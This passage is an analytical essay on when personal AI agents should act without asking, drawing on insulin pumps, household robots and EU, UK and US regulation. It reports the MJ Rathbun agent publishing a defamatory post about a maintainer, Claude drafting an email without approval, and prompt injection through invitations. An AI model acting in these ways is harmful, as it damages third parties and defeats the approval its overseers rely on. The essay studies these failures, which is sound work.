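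Other limits reduce the damage that any one mistake can do. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025) describes NEO, a robot made by 1X, as soft-bodied and slow-moving. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told reporters that NEO can't pick up anything very heavy, hot or sharp. The soft body limits harm even if the model misunderstands an instruction, but the rule about hot objects is weaker if the robot has to recognise that a pan is hot.

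In the United States, companies can sell household robots without a regulator's approval. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against a dangerous product, for instance by seeking a recall, but usually after people own it. The international standard ISO 13482 sets safety requirements for personal care robots, but following it is voluntary for American companies. So 1X decides which actions its robot NEO may take without asking, and owners can narrow them with the settings 1X provides.

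### A pump that adjusts insulin without asking

Hybrid closed-loop systems have been delivering insulin without asking the user since before ChatGPT existed. Each system combines a glucose sensor, a dosing algorithm and a pump. It does only this one job and isn't a language-model agent. Most users have type 1 diabetes.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too much insulin can cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness. If they take too little, their glucose rises, which can quickly cause a life-threatening build-up of acids and damages the body over years. The right amount changes with food, exercise, illness and sleep.

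Control-IQ, an algorithm from the pump maker Tandem Diabetes Care, is one example. Innolitics, which republishes the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes how it adjusts the dose. The whole system works like this:

1. **Sensor.** A sensor under the skin sends a glucose reading, typically every five minutes.
2. **Prediction.** The algorithm uses the readings to predict where glucose is heading.
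3. **Dose.** The pump raises, lowers or suspends the steady background dose. If the algorithm predicts that glucose will exceed a set threshold, the pump can also give a correction dose.
4. **Alarm.** The system alerts the user to problems such as low glucose, a blocked pump or a failed sensor. The user may have to eat some sugar, because the pump can withhold insulin but can't take back what it has delivered.
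5. **Meals.** Before eating, the user enters the amount of carbohydrate. The system calculates a dose, and the user confirms it.

The background adjustments are act-then-notify, and the notice is usually a graph on a screen. The meal dose is ask-then-act, which is why the system is only a hybrid. Injected insulin takes longer to work than a sandwich takes to raise glucose, so the dose should come before the meal, when the user knows about the sandwich but the sensor can't detect it.

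### What the trials found

Brown and colleagues' 2019 trial, the main trial of Control-IQ, is close to a direct comparison of two modes. They randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 14 or over, to use either Control-IQ or a sensor and pump without it for six months. People in the second group chose their own doses, much as the user of an advise-only agent would make their own decisions.

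Researchers measured the share of time that glucose stayed within the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L). With Control-IQ, it rose from 61% to 71%, or about two hours and 24 minutes more a day, according to the review *New closed-loop insulin systems*. In the other group, it was 59% at both the start and the end. People with Control-IQ also spent less time with low glucose than the other group, so the algorithm hadn't simply given everyone more insulin. Every participant completed the trial.

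Smaller studies have had similar results. In *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump*, 36 adults tried a different automated system and a manually controlled pump for 12 days each. Time in range was 69% with automation and 61% without, and time below the range was 1.6% with automation and 3.5% without. The automation ran 90.2% of the time, so people had to manage without it for more than two hours a day on average.

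Other researchers have removed the meal announcement as well. *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes* analysed 26 people who used such a system for one period and their usual insulin treatment for another. Their glucose was in range 66.3% of the time with automation and 32.3% without it. The gain is much larger than in the Control-IQ trial, but these people had poor glucose control on their usual treatment. Many people with type 2 diabetes still make some insulin, so the result doesn't show that people with type 1 can stop announcing meals.

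Some people built their own systems with the open-source Loop rather than wait for a manufacturer. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* followed Loop users for six months. Their time in range rose from 67% to 73%, and the effect was visible on the first day. The study had no comparison group, and the review *The Artificial Pancreas and Type 1 Diabetes* cautions that researchers can't establish how well a system works without one. People who build their own medical device may also be unusually attentive to it.

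### How the FDA authorises the algorithm

The FDA authorised Control-IQ on 13 December 2019, five months after Tandem applied. By law, a new type of medical device starts in class III, the class for the highest risks. The agency moved this one to class II, on condition that it and later devices of the same type meet a list of requirements. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets them out. A company has to:

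- provide clinical data from the kinds of people who will use the device, in realistic situations, and warn against use in children unless evidence shows that it is safe for them
- run a study showing that the intended users can operate it safely
- show that treatment stays safe when the sensor, algorithm and pump lose contact with each other, and when the data falls outside the expected range
- accept glucose readings only from sensors, and send commands only to pumps, that the FDA has cleared for this purpose or specifically judged suitable
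- keep a record of commands, faults, alarms and lost connections.

Designers of approval prompts can learn from the study of users. The FDA doesn't assume that clear instructions are enough to make people use a device correctly. An equivalent test for a personal agent would measure how often ordinary users refuse a harmful action when asked to approve it, as Anthropic did with its paid testers.

A company can take a shorter route with a similar algorithm if it shows that the algorithm is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA cleared Control-IQ+, an updated version, this way in May 2025 (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*). In December, it cleared a version of the algorithm for Omnipod 5, a pump worn on the skin (FDA, 2025). The Omnipod 5 algorithm runs on the pump itself, and users can turn it off and control their insulin manually.

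These systems can still cause harm after they are authorised. The FDA warned in 2019 that Control-IQ could calculate a wrong dose or deliver insulin late, and that lost connections and security flaws could also lead to a wrong dose, according to Health Data Management's *FDA clears interoperable automated glycemic controller*. The agency decided that the benefits justified those risks for one task, with known sensors and pumps, after a trial measured the results.

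### When nobody answers the prompt

If Gemini asks whether to open a window and gets no answer, the window stays shut and the user goes without fresh air for a while. An insulin pump has no comparably safe way to wait, because it is already delivering insulin when it asks. Suppose a woman is asleep at two in the morning and her glucose is falling. If the pump asks to reduce the dose and keeps the old rate until she answers, her glucose falls further while she sleeps. If it stops delivering insulin whenever she doesn't answer, she may have too little by morning.

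Asking would also be impractical while she was awake. A reading every five minutes gives the algorithm 288 chances a day to adjust the dose, 96 of them during eight hours of sleep. Nobody could consider that many prompts, and approving them out of habit would only delay the adjustments.

This is a problem for the policy that Waghmare and Sufi proposed, under which an agent never takes an irreversible action on its own. Insulin can't be taken back once delivered, yet people in the trials did better when the pump delivered it without asking. The policy makes more sense for a single large action than for a series of small ones, because what matters is how much harm the device can do before something corrects it. Each background adjustment is small, and the algorithm can compensate after the next reading by giving less.

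The need for speed justifies automatic dosing only if the dosing can be tested first. Researchers can test an insulin algorithm thoroughly because it has the same measurable goal in every home. They counted the hours that 168 people spent with their glucose in the target range and how often it fell too low. A household robot has no comparable measure because its tasks vary so much. It might fold a shirt in one home and open the door to a stranger in another, and 1X says NEO's abilities will grow with every software update. A company could test particular chores, such as carrying a glass past a toddler, but good results on one chore would be weak evidence about another.

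A narrow task also gives an attacker fewer ways to interfere. The algorithm accepts glucose readings from a securely paired sensor. It can't read a calendar, so an attacker can't give it instructions through an invitation. They would have to break into the connection or the software, which is possible but much harder than sending an email. Gemini is useful because it reads whatever people send its owner, but this also made the attack on the windows possible.

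A cold house can harm a frail person overnight, so requiring approval for every heating change could be dangerous, but so could letting an assistant set any temperature. If the thermostat itself refuses anything outside, say, 17 to 23°C, the assistant can adjust the heating within that range and report afterwards. The owner can test those limits in an afternoon. A portable heater on a smart outlet has no such limits and can only be switched on or off, so the assistant should ask before turning it on but not before turning it off.

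## Messages and posts sent in a person's name

A simple limit can keep a thermostat from being set to a dangerous temperature, but no limit that simple will stop a message that damages someone's reputation. In February 2026, an agent named MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh after he turned down its code for matplotlib, a software library for drawing graphs that he helps maintain as a volunteer.

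### What the agent published

The software library Matplotlib gets about 130 million downloads a month, according to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026). Its maintainers were struggling with a surge of poor AI-written code, so they required every submission to involve a person who understood the change. Rathbun submitted a change to make the library faster, but Shambaugh closed the request because he had reserved the task for new programmers to learn on.

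A second post under the agent's name, Rathbun (2026), in *Two Hours of War*, lists what the agent did next:

1. It searched GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, for Shambaugh's past work and found at least seven accepted speed improvements.
2. It compared one of them, a 25% speedup, with its own 36% and called the different outcomes hypocrisy.
3. It wrote a post about him and published it on its own website.
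4. It added a comment with a link to the post under the closed request.

In the comment, which Willison (2026) reproduced, the agent told Shambaugh, "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." In the post, which was about 1,100 words long, it claimed that he was insecure, felt threatened by AI and was protecting a "little fiefdom". Shambaugh says it also presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet. The agent later published an apology but left the original post online.

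Shambaugh's follow-up, *More Things Have Happened*, says that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where people had followed a direct link to its blog. Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations he had never written. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported that the site later admitted AI had fabricated them and withdrew the article. Meanwhile, the maintainers decided that the speedup varied too much between machines to be worth having.

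### Instructions and supervision

The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February and called it a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh's *The Operator Came Forward* reproduces much of the operator's statement. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the program that deleted Yue's emails. It had its own accounts and ran in an isolated virtual machine, which protected the operator's private data but not the people the agent wrote about.

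The operator told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, set its own reminders, and blog often about its work. The blog took the place of messages to the operator, so the operator could not have learned of the attack from the blog before the public could.

The agent sometimes reported that someone had commented on its code. The operator says the usual answer was "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew criticism, the operator told the agent to act more professionally, but kept it running for another six days.

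A text file described the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down, to call things out, to champion free speech and not to be an "asshole". Shambaugh found the file remarkably ordinary, with none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file, and the operator claims not to know when some of the lines appeared.

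### What remains unverified

Nobody has publicly identified the operator, who could have invented the personality file. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* also lists the underlying model as unknown. The operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing, since the operator denies directing the attack.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction or review, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. His *Forensics and More Fallout* supports the first explanation with GitHub records, which show activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The post appeared eight hours into that period. But the operator could have sent an instruction during that time, and people do pose as agents. 404 Media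 notes that Moltbook, a social network for agents, contained a huge amount of clearly human activity.

Shambaugh argues that it matters little to the rest of us whether a person ordered the post, because targeted harassment is now easy either way. That is right about the harm, but the remedy depends on the operator's intent. An approval prompt showing the full text would have given a careless operator a chance to stop the post, but it would not have deterred one who wanted to publish it.

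Unlike a typical personal agent, Rathbun also wrote under its own name. Its operator stayed anonymous and had little reputation at stake. Someone whose agent writes from her own account has more reason to supervise it, but her recipients have less reason to suspect a model wrote the message.

### The person who bears the harm

Shambaugh had no say in the agent's settings, yet the attack was on his reputation. An owner who considers only her own losses will ask for too few prompts. In the earlier invented example, a bad public post did €500 of damage. Suppose €10 of that falls on the owner, as embarrassment, and €490 on the person insulted. If she counts only her own €10, a prompt prevents €0.25 of loss on average but takes €0.40 of extra attention, so she should let the agent post without asking first. The prompt is clearly worthwhile if she counts the full €500, because it then prevents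 €12.50 of loss on average.

Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack writing his own account of it, and he thinks his account worked. But he was unusually well prepared. He already knew that an AI agent had written the attack, not an obsessive person who might come after him, and he had removed his personal details from data brokers' websites. He still worries that a future employer's chatbot will find the attack and treat it as fact.

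An owner can't always tell from an approval prompt how a friend will take a message, as with the joke in the dinner message. If the friend has written that her father is ill, the reply "Thanks for letting me know" looks harmless unless the owner remembers what it is answering. The owner also can't tell whether the friend will guess that the agent wrote it.

### How recipients judge AI-written messages

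In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein and colleagues had pairs of people discuss a policy question by text. Some could tap short replies that an algorithm suggested. The suggestions made conversations faster and more positive, and people rated partners who used them as closer and more cooperative. But people who merely suspected their partner of using suggestions rated that partner worse.

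*Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which people trusted a sender less after learning that AI had been involved, because they took its use as a sign of low effort and insincerity. Users of AI writing tools considered them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for messages to people close to them. The paper also cites a study in which writers felt little ownership of AI-generated text but still declared themselves its authors, so people probably won't volunteer that an agent helped them.

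*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) examines why a label has this effect. Participants read a message that either apologised or blamed someone, with or without a label saying that AI had helped, and judged how likely it was to come from a warm or a cold person. The label made messages less informative about the sender's character, so a labelled apology is weaker evidence of kindness and a labelled accusation is weaker evidence of unkindness. On this account, disclosure hurts the sender most when the message is meant to show that they care.

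Recipients usually aren't told when AI wrote a message. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), participants imagined receiving an email. ChatGPT had generated all the emails, but some participants were told that the sender hadn't used AI, for example, and others that they couldn't be sure. People formed overly positive impressions of senders even though AI writing tools are now widespread. An owner who doesn't disclose her agent's role may therefore get credit for care she didn't take, and she loses some of that credit if she discloses it.

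Both 2025 studies used imagined senders, so they can't show what happens when someone discovers that a longtime friend has been delegating her replies to an agent. They also don't distinguish messages the sender read and approved from messages an agent sent alone. If people object mainly to the lack of effort, they will probably mind the unapproved messages more.

### The duty to disclose

Since users have a reason to keep quiet, disclosure may depend on the law. Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, companies that provide AI systems intended to interact directly with people must design them so that people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. It covers open-source systems too. The EU postponed other parts of the Act in 2026, but this duty has applied since 2 August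 2026.

Article 50 doesn't mention agents that write in their owner's name. If the agent drafts an email and the owner reads and sends it, the recipient is dealing with her, and its disclosure duty probably doesn't apply. If the agent exchanges six messages with her friend to settle a date, the friend is arguably interacting with an AI, which isn't obvious from the owner's name and account. The agent's vendor would then have to build in a notice. It is unclear whether a single message that the agent sends without review counts as direct interaction.

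Two other duties in the article could matter here. Companies whose systems generate text must mark the output so that software can detect its origin, though they have some extra time to do this for systems already on the market. A friend reading an ordinary email wouldn't see such a mark. Organisations and professionals who use AI to generate text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose that they did so.

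That last duty has an exception for text that a person has reviewed, if someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A company might claim the exception because an employee tapped "allow" on a post, even if the employee barely read it. The duty also doesn't bind people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and Rathbun's operator may be one of them.

Disclosure wouldn't have protected Shambaugh, who knew he was dealing with an AI but couldn't find out who ran it. Article 50 doesn't include the rules he wants, which would make agents traceable to their operators, hold operators liable and require platforms to enforce both.

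### Four messages compared

Suppose an agent can write from its owner's accounts. The table shows how each mode would work for four common actions.

| Action | Advise-only | Ask-then-act | Act-then-notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a meeting | Adds work for little benefit | The prompt shows the time, place and host, but the slot may go before she answers | She can still cancel, though the host may have made plans |
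| Replying to a friend | She can change the words before she sends them | Suits arrangements; makes it too easy to approve a thoughtless personal reply | The friend may respond to something the owner has never read |
| Writing to an employer | Gives her time to reconsider a complaint or resignation | Suits routine messages, such as reporting a sick day | The employer may act on a mistaken promise or admission |
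| Posting publicly | She publishes the text herself and sees where it will appear | Protects others only if she reads the whole text | Strangers may copy the post before she sees the notice |

The meeting is the best case for letting the agent act without asking first, because almost everything that matters about it is in the invitation, and a standing rule can limit the agent to people she knows and hours she has marked as free. The agent should still ask about invitations from strangers, which can contain prompt injections, as the attack on Gemini showed.

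When the user is writing to a friend, how much the agent may do depends more on the subject of the message than on which friend receives it. The agent can send "Seven works for me" once she taps to approve it, or without asking if she has already agreed to dinner. It should draft a condolence or an apology but leave the sending to her, because such a message is valuable partly because she thought about it. An employer is less likely than a friend to object to AI help with a formal email, but a mistake could affect her job. She should approve routine work messages before the agent sends them, and she should send anything about pay, a complaint or her resignation herself.

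A public post can harm the most people, and asking the user to approve it first is weak protection, since almost half of Yan's participants with an "ask" rule approved a post that nobody had requested. Advise-only is the better default. Copying and pasting a post takes the user a minute, which is little for someone who posts twice a week. A shop that posts its opening hours every morning could reasonably allow that one kind of post in advance.

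### Delays, recipient lists and name checks

A delay before an agent sends a message gives its owner time to stop it. Gmail lets people cancel an email for up to 30 seconds, which is enough to catch a wrong address they notice at once. An agent's owner may need an hour or more because she didn't write the message and may not be looking at her phone.

The length of the delay matters less than what the agent does when it ends. If the agent then sends the message, it treats her silence as consent, and an operator as detached as Rathbun's could easily have let an hour pass without objecting. If it leaves the message in her drafts, she is as protected as under ask-then-act but does not have to answer immediately. That would suit an email to her employer, but not a message telling a friend that she is running ten minutes late.

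An enforced list of known recipients keeps an agent from writing to strangers, including attackers. But it can't stop the agent from sending a known recipient the wrong message, such as sending a colleague a complaint about them. It also doesn't limit who reads a public post. Rathbun's operator had told the agent to blog, so the agent's own website would have been on any list of approved destinations.

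A filter could instead hold any post that names a private individual until the owner has read it. Rathbun's post had Shambaugh's name in its title and his GitHub username near the top, so even a simple search for names could have caught it. The filter would also delay a harmless thank-you to a colleague and miss an attack that identified someone only by their job.

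## Whether users, vendors or regulators should set the defaults

A filter that holds back posts about private individuals would have helped Shambaugh only if someone had made Rathbun's operator use it. The operator had little reason to switch it on. OpenClaw's makers could have turned it on by default, but anyone can change open-source code. Legislators could have required it if they had anticipated the case.

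### The user's claim to decide

The money, home and friends at stake are the user's, and she knows things about them that nobody else does. A £30 purchase is trivial for one person but several days' food for another. A public post about tonight's concert is harmless for most people but could endanger someone whose former partner is looking for her. Each prompt takes more effort for a person who has trouble using a touchscreen. L and c in the earlier comparison therefore differ from person to person, and any single setting will be wrong for many people.

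Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, has worked with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab on how consumers might authorise agents. Its paper *The Future of Consumer-Authorized AI Agents* describes a workshop with people from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Visa and other organisations. Participants strongly agreed that consumers need detailed control, clear explanations of what an agent does and an easy way to change or revoke permissions. The goal was a market "that consumers actively manage".

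The workshop also listed "permission fatigue" among the problems to solve. This is a difficulty for the plan because detailed control means more settings and prompts, and Yan's participants mostly put off deciding even when they had only four categories to set.

Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* objects that OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with the promise that "you're always in control", but left users to weigh up what information to give it. A setting that let OpenAI train its models on ordinary users' data was also on by default, and Privacy International thinks it should be opt-in. A right to decide isn't worth much if people need to find a guide to the settings to use it, and the company can still point to those settings after something goes wrong.

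Users' preferences can inform a default even if few users set it themselves. UK regulators cite a survey in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026). This suggests that a vendor whose agent buys without asking isn't following its customers' wishes. However, the survey measured trust, so it doesn't show which mode people would choose after a month with an agent.

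*Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026) sets out joint tips from two UK regulators, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law. The regulators advise people to look for the settings that control when an agent needs approval, and to remember that they "can start with the most limited mode". This is sensible, but Google describes no choice of modes for Gemini Spark. And if the most limited mode is a good place for newcomers to start, a vendor could make it the default.

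The case for users is weakest where someone else bears the harm, as Shambaugh did.

### What vendors know and what they gain

Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file once in every 1,000 deletions, and each user has it delete ten files a week. On average, a user would wait almost two years to see a mistake. A vendor with a million users would have 10,000 mistakes a week to learn from. It could find out which kinds of file are most often deleted by mistake and change the default overnight.

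Agents can also improve faster than legislators can revise a rule. Anthropic tracked how its own staff used Claude Code between August and December 2025. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A rule based on the August figures would have been out of date within months, at least for expert programmers.

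But a vendor can learn only from the errors it sees. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests from other firms' software into one session, so it may see an agent send an email without knowing the task. A tactless message to a friend may never appear in anyone's records as a mistake.

Vendors also have interests of their own. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives the example of Alexa for Shopping, an Amazon agent that uses a customer's shopping history to recommend and buy products. Amazon doesn't tell customers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against others, or whether advertising deals affect the recommendations. An approval prompt doesn't help, because it shows only the product the agent chose.

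A vendor may not slow down even when it knows its agent makes errors. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November 2026. Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026) summarises press reports that Meta staff had raised concerns about Muse's performance, and that Muse had once sent a message containing random bank balances. The Financial Conduct Authority's head of innovation said Meta had declined a suggestion to test Muse in the regulator's sandbox, a supervised trial. Meta said it had "engaged constructively" with regulators. These accounts are second-hand and don't establish how common the errors were, or whether Meta had fixed them by the launch.

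Vendors do lose customers when their agents make mistakes. In another survey that Lewis Silkin reports, 60% of consumers said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. Even if only half of them meant it, vendors would have a strong reason to be cautious. But customers notice a wrong delivery and usually don't notice that a cheaper hotel was available, so the fear of losing them does little to stop vendors from steering their choices.

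### A duty of loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues would leave vendors in charge of their products but make them fiduciaries, legally obliged to put users' interests first, as a lawyer must put a client's. The duty would fall on both the company that trained the model and the company that offers the agent. It couldn't fall on the software, which isn't a legal person and has no assets to pay damages. They think legislation is necessary because the existing law of agency requires more direct control than users have over vendors.

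The companies would have to:

- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees
- avoid steering users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine users' interests
- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else
- obtain the user's affirmative consent before certain high-stakes actions, or in sensitive areas that a statute defines, such as financial services.

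Only the consent requirement sets a mode directly. Genasci Smith and colleagues reject a prompt for every action, which they say would undermine the purpose of agents. They leave the list of high-stakes actions to legislators, so it isn't clear whether buying a coffee would count as one. The ban on steering could also affect defaults. A vendor would have trouble defending an agent that bought from the vendor's own shop without asking but asked before buying from any rival.

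Enforcement would be difficult, because users can't see most breaches and each one does them little harm. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits wouldn't be enough. They also want companies to report unauthorised actions, financial damage and harmful departures from instructions to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

A duty to the user also doesn't protect other people. If Rathbun's operator had wanted an attack on Shambaugh, the agent would have met that duty by writing it. The consent that the duty requires can also count against the user. Media Drum World points out that someone who taps "yes" on a wrong order from Muse may find it harder to argue that the mistake wasn't theirs.

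### Protecting other people and limiting competition

An agent that uses its owner's contacts to send invitations handles information about all of them, as Malcolm notes. An agent with access to an inbox handles data about correspondents who have never used it, according to The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). None of these people can change the agent's settings. A regulator can act for them, but a user or vendor may have little reason to.

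A regulator can also stop vendors from loosening their safeguards to keep up with each other. Two vendors might each want their agent to ask the user before posting in public, but only if the other's agent does too. A rule that binds both vendors makes that possible.

Regulators risk writing a rule that produces prompts nobody reads. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that it was too early to mandate particular forms of oversight. It wrote that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It reasoned that experienced users move from approving steps to watching the work, and that approving each step becomes impractical as a task gets longer. In other firms' software running on its models, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic wants regulators to ask whether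 people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene.

This is a good argument against prompting for every action, and the later experiment with paid testers strengthens it, since fewer people refused a dangerous command after many prompts. But it gives little reason to drop prompts before a few kinds of action. If repetition makes people careless, reserving prompts for rare and serious actions should make them more useful. Someone watching an agent also can't intervene in time when an action takes a second, such as publishing a post. And the drop from 87% to 67% reflects only how people supervise complex tasks now, which may be the problem. Genasci Smith and colleagues don't want approval for everything either, so they and Anthropic disagree less than it first appears.

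Regulators are slow to write new guidance. The ICO plans to publish its guidance on agents in spring 2027, months after Muse arrived. They can be quicker under existing laws. LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant* reported that the CMA got Meta to make its terms fairer in a few weeks of talks before the launch. But changing terms is easier than changing how an agent behaves, and the CMA said it still had to examine how Muse worked in practice.

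Companies have asked UK regulators for rules based on outcomes and tied to levels of autonomy, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). IAPP's *UK DRCF highlights risk-based approach to agentic AI* says that organisations would also rather avoid new legislation specific to agents. Companies can be expected to prefer flexible rules, but a rule such as "no one outside the household can unlock the door through the agent" will stay useful longer than one about what an approval button must look like.

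### Certificates for an agent's autonomy

The certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would let an outside body limit an agent's autonomy without designing the product. A developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The outside body, which could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company, would run its own private tests, then issue a certificate or ask the developer to revise the agent or the evidence.

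Because the examiner tests behaviour, it could catch an agent that breaks its own rules, as Michael and Roesner caught Claude drafting an email without approval. A certification body could run thousands of such trials before an agent is released.

The certificate would apply only to an agent with a particular model, instructions, tools and working environment. A developer that added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment would have to renew the certificate, perhaps through a faster procedure for small changes. Vendors of personal agents revise them every few weeks, so an examiner would either fall behind or approve many changes with little scrutiny.

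A single maximum level is also too coarse for a personal agent. A certificate that makes the user the approver is based on the assumption that her approval is a real check. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money after one tap may be about as risky as one that needs no tap. They also ask how to detect a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, that exploits her inattention to get risky actions approved. A body that certified each kind of action separately and tested how ordinary people respond to the prompts would learn much more, but the tests would cost more.

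### What general law already requires

Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires data protection by default, as does the UK's version. Unless someone changes the settings, an organisation that controls personal data must process only what each purpose needs. This covers how much data it collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps it and who can see it. For example, an agent that books dinners shouldn't read ten years of email by default.

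The article also comes close to setting a default for public posts, because organisations must ensure that personal data doesn't, by default, become accessible to an indefinite number of people "without the individual's intervention". The rule clearly applies to a social network that wants to make every new profile public by default, but its effect on agents is less certain. An owner who tells her agent to blog has intervened in some sense, but if the post is about someone else, that person is arguably the one who ought to intervene.

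It may also be unclear which company owes the duty. SCL's *When AI Acts*, an article for technology lawyers, explains that several organisations may supply an agent's model, tools and data, which makes it harder to work out who controls the personal data.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. These include AI for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. An agent that books restaurants would normally fall outside both groups. The EU has postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products.

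Even then, Article 14 mostly requires that people *can* oversee a system. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. This is close to what Anthropic recommends. The article's one rule requiring approval first is that two people generally have to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it.

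European contract law gives some force to the limits a user sets on her agent. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, explains that an agent's click generally binds its user only within the authority she gave it, unless a shop could reasonably believe the agent had more. The EU's digital identity wallet could carry proof of that authority, such as permission to spend up to €100 on her behalf. Rida also notes that the Digital Services Act bans interfaces that seriously impair people's ability to choose freely. That ban covers online platforms, though, and an agent's settings page may not be part of one.

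The CMA said in March 2026 that UK consumer law applies whether people or AI make the decisions. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) addresses businesses that use agents for jobs such as refunds and customer queries. Companies that break the law risk fines of up to 10% of their global turnover (Black, 2026, *CMA Focus On Agentic AI And Impact On Consumers*). A retailer is responsible for its own agent even if another company built it, but this doesn't directly settle what happens when a customer's agent misunderstands her. The CMA had Meta promise "reasonable skill and care" in its terms for Muse.

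The CMA, the ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority and Ofcom, the communications regulator, work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* describes their joint statement of 30 October 2026 on how existing law applies to personal agents. It asks businesses to think about how consumers give an agent permission but doesn't prescribe the form. An earlier DRCF paper on the future of agents called for clear thresholds at which agents defer to people, and for human involvement that is more than a formality. According to Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI*, that paper explicitly doesn't represent the regulators' policy.

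Singapore's voluntary 2026 framework for agentic AI advises organisations to define checkpoints at which a person has to approve what an agent does. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw in banks, government agencies and state-owned companies. The authorities cited prompt injection, malicious plugins and the risk that the agent would misrepresent what users wanted. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August 2026, would require vendors to register with the FTC and would ban agents from benefiting their provider to the user's detriment.

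| Rule | Binding? | Does it set a default for a kind of action? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 25 | Yes | Nearly: no publication of personal data to an unlimited audience without the individual's intervention |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Only for remote biometric identification |
| UK consumer law | Yes; the CMA's guidance explains it | No |
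| DRCF statement and paper | No | No |
| Singapore's framework | No | It recommends human approval at important checkpoints |
| Chinese restrictions on OpenClaw | They target banks, government bodies and state-owned companies | No, they restrict use of the whole program |
| AI AGENT Act | No, a draft | No, it mainly covers registration, security and conflicts of interest |

Payment law in the EU and the UK requires authentication for many purchases, but none of the binding rules in the table requires vendors to make a personal agent ask before it sends a message, deletes a file or unlocks a door.

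### A legal floor with adjustable settings above it

The arguments for users, vendors and regulators apply to different parts of the decision, so one way forward is to divide it:

- **The law sets a floor** for a short list of actions that can seriously harm other people or that nobody can undo.
- **The vendor chooses a starting setting** for each kind of action, at the floor or above it, and publishes the setting with the error rates behind it.
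- **The user can tighten any setting at once.** Loosening one takes some effort, and she can't go below the floor.

The minimum protection has to be an enforced permission, but it doesn't have to be a prompt. A spending cap, a PIN or a trash folder that the agent can't empty also protects people, and none of them depends on someone reading repeated requests carefully.

Users should have to loosen an agent's permissions outside the approval prompt, for one kind of action at a time, with a limit and an expiry date. OpenAI instead offers "always allow" on the prompt itself, where the user is most likely to be in a hurry. British gambling rules already make it harder to loosen a limit than to tighten it. A site must apply a lower deposit limit as soon as it can, but a customer who raises her limit must wait at least 24 hours and then confirm the change.

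Changing the setting should take little enough effort that people who would benefit still do it. In the earlier invented example, a purchase prompt took attention worth €0.40 more than a notice did. If changing the setting takes effort worth €2, a user recovers that after five purchases. Someone who orders groceries every week would find the change worthwhile, while someone who only wants to dismiss the current prompt probably wouldn't.

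If a vendor removes a confirmation prompt, existing users should keep it until they agree to the change. The Legal 500 recommends similar terms for contracts between businesses and agent suppliers, which could require notice, testing or approval before the supplier removes a confirmation step.

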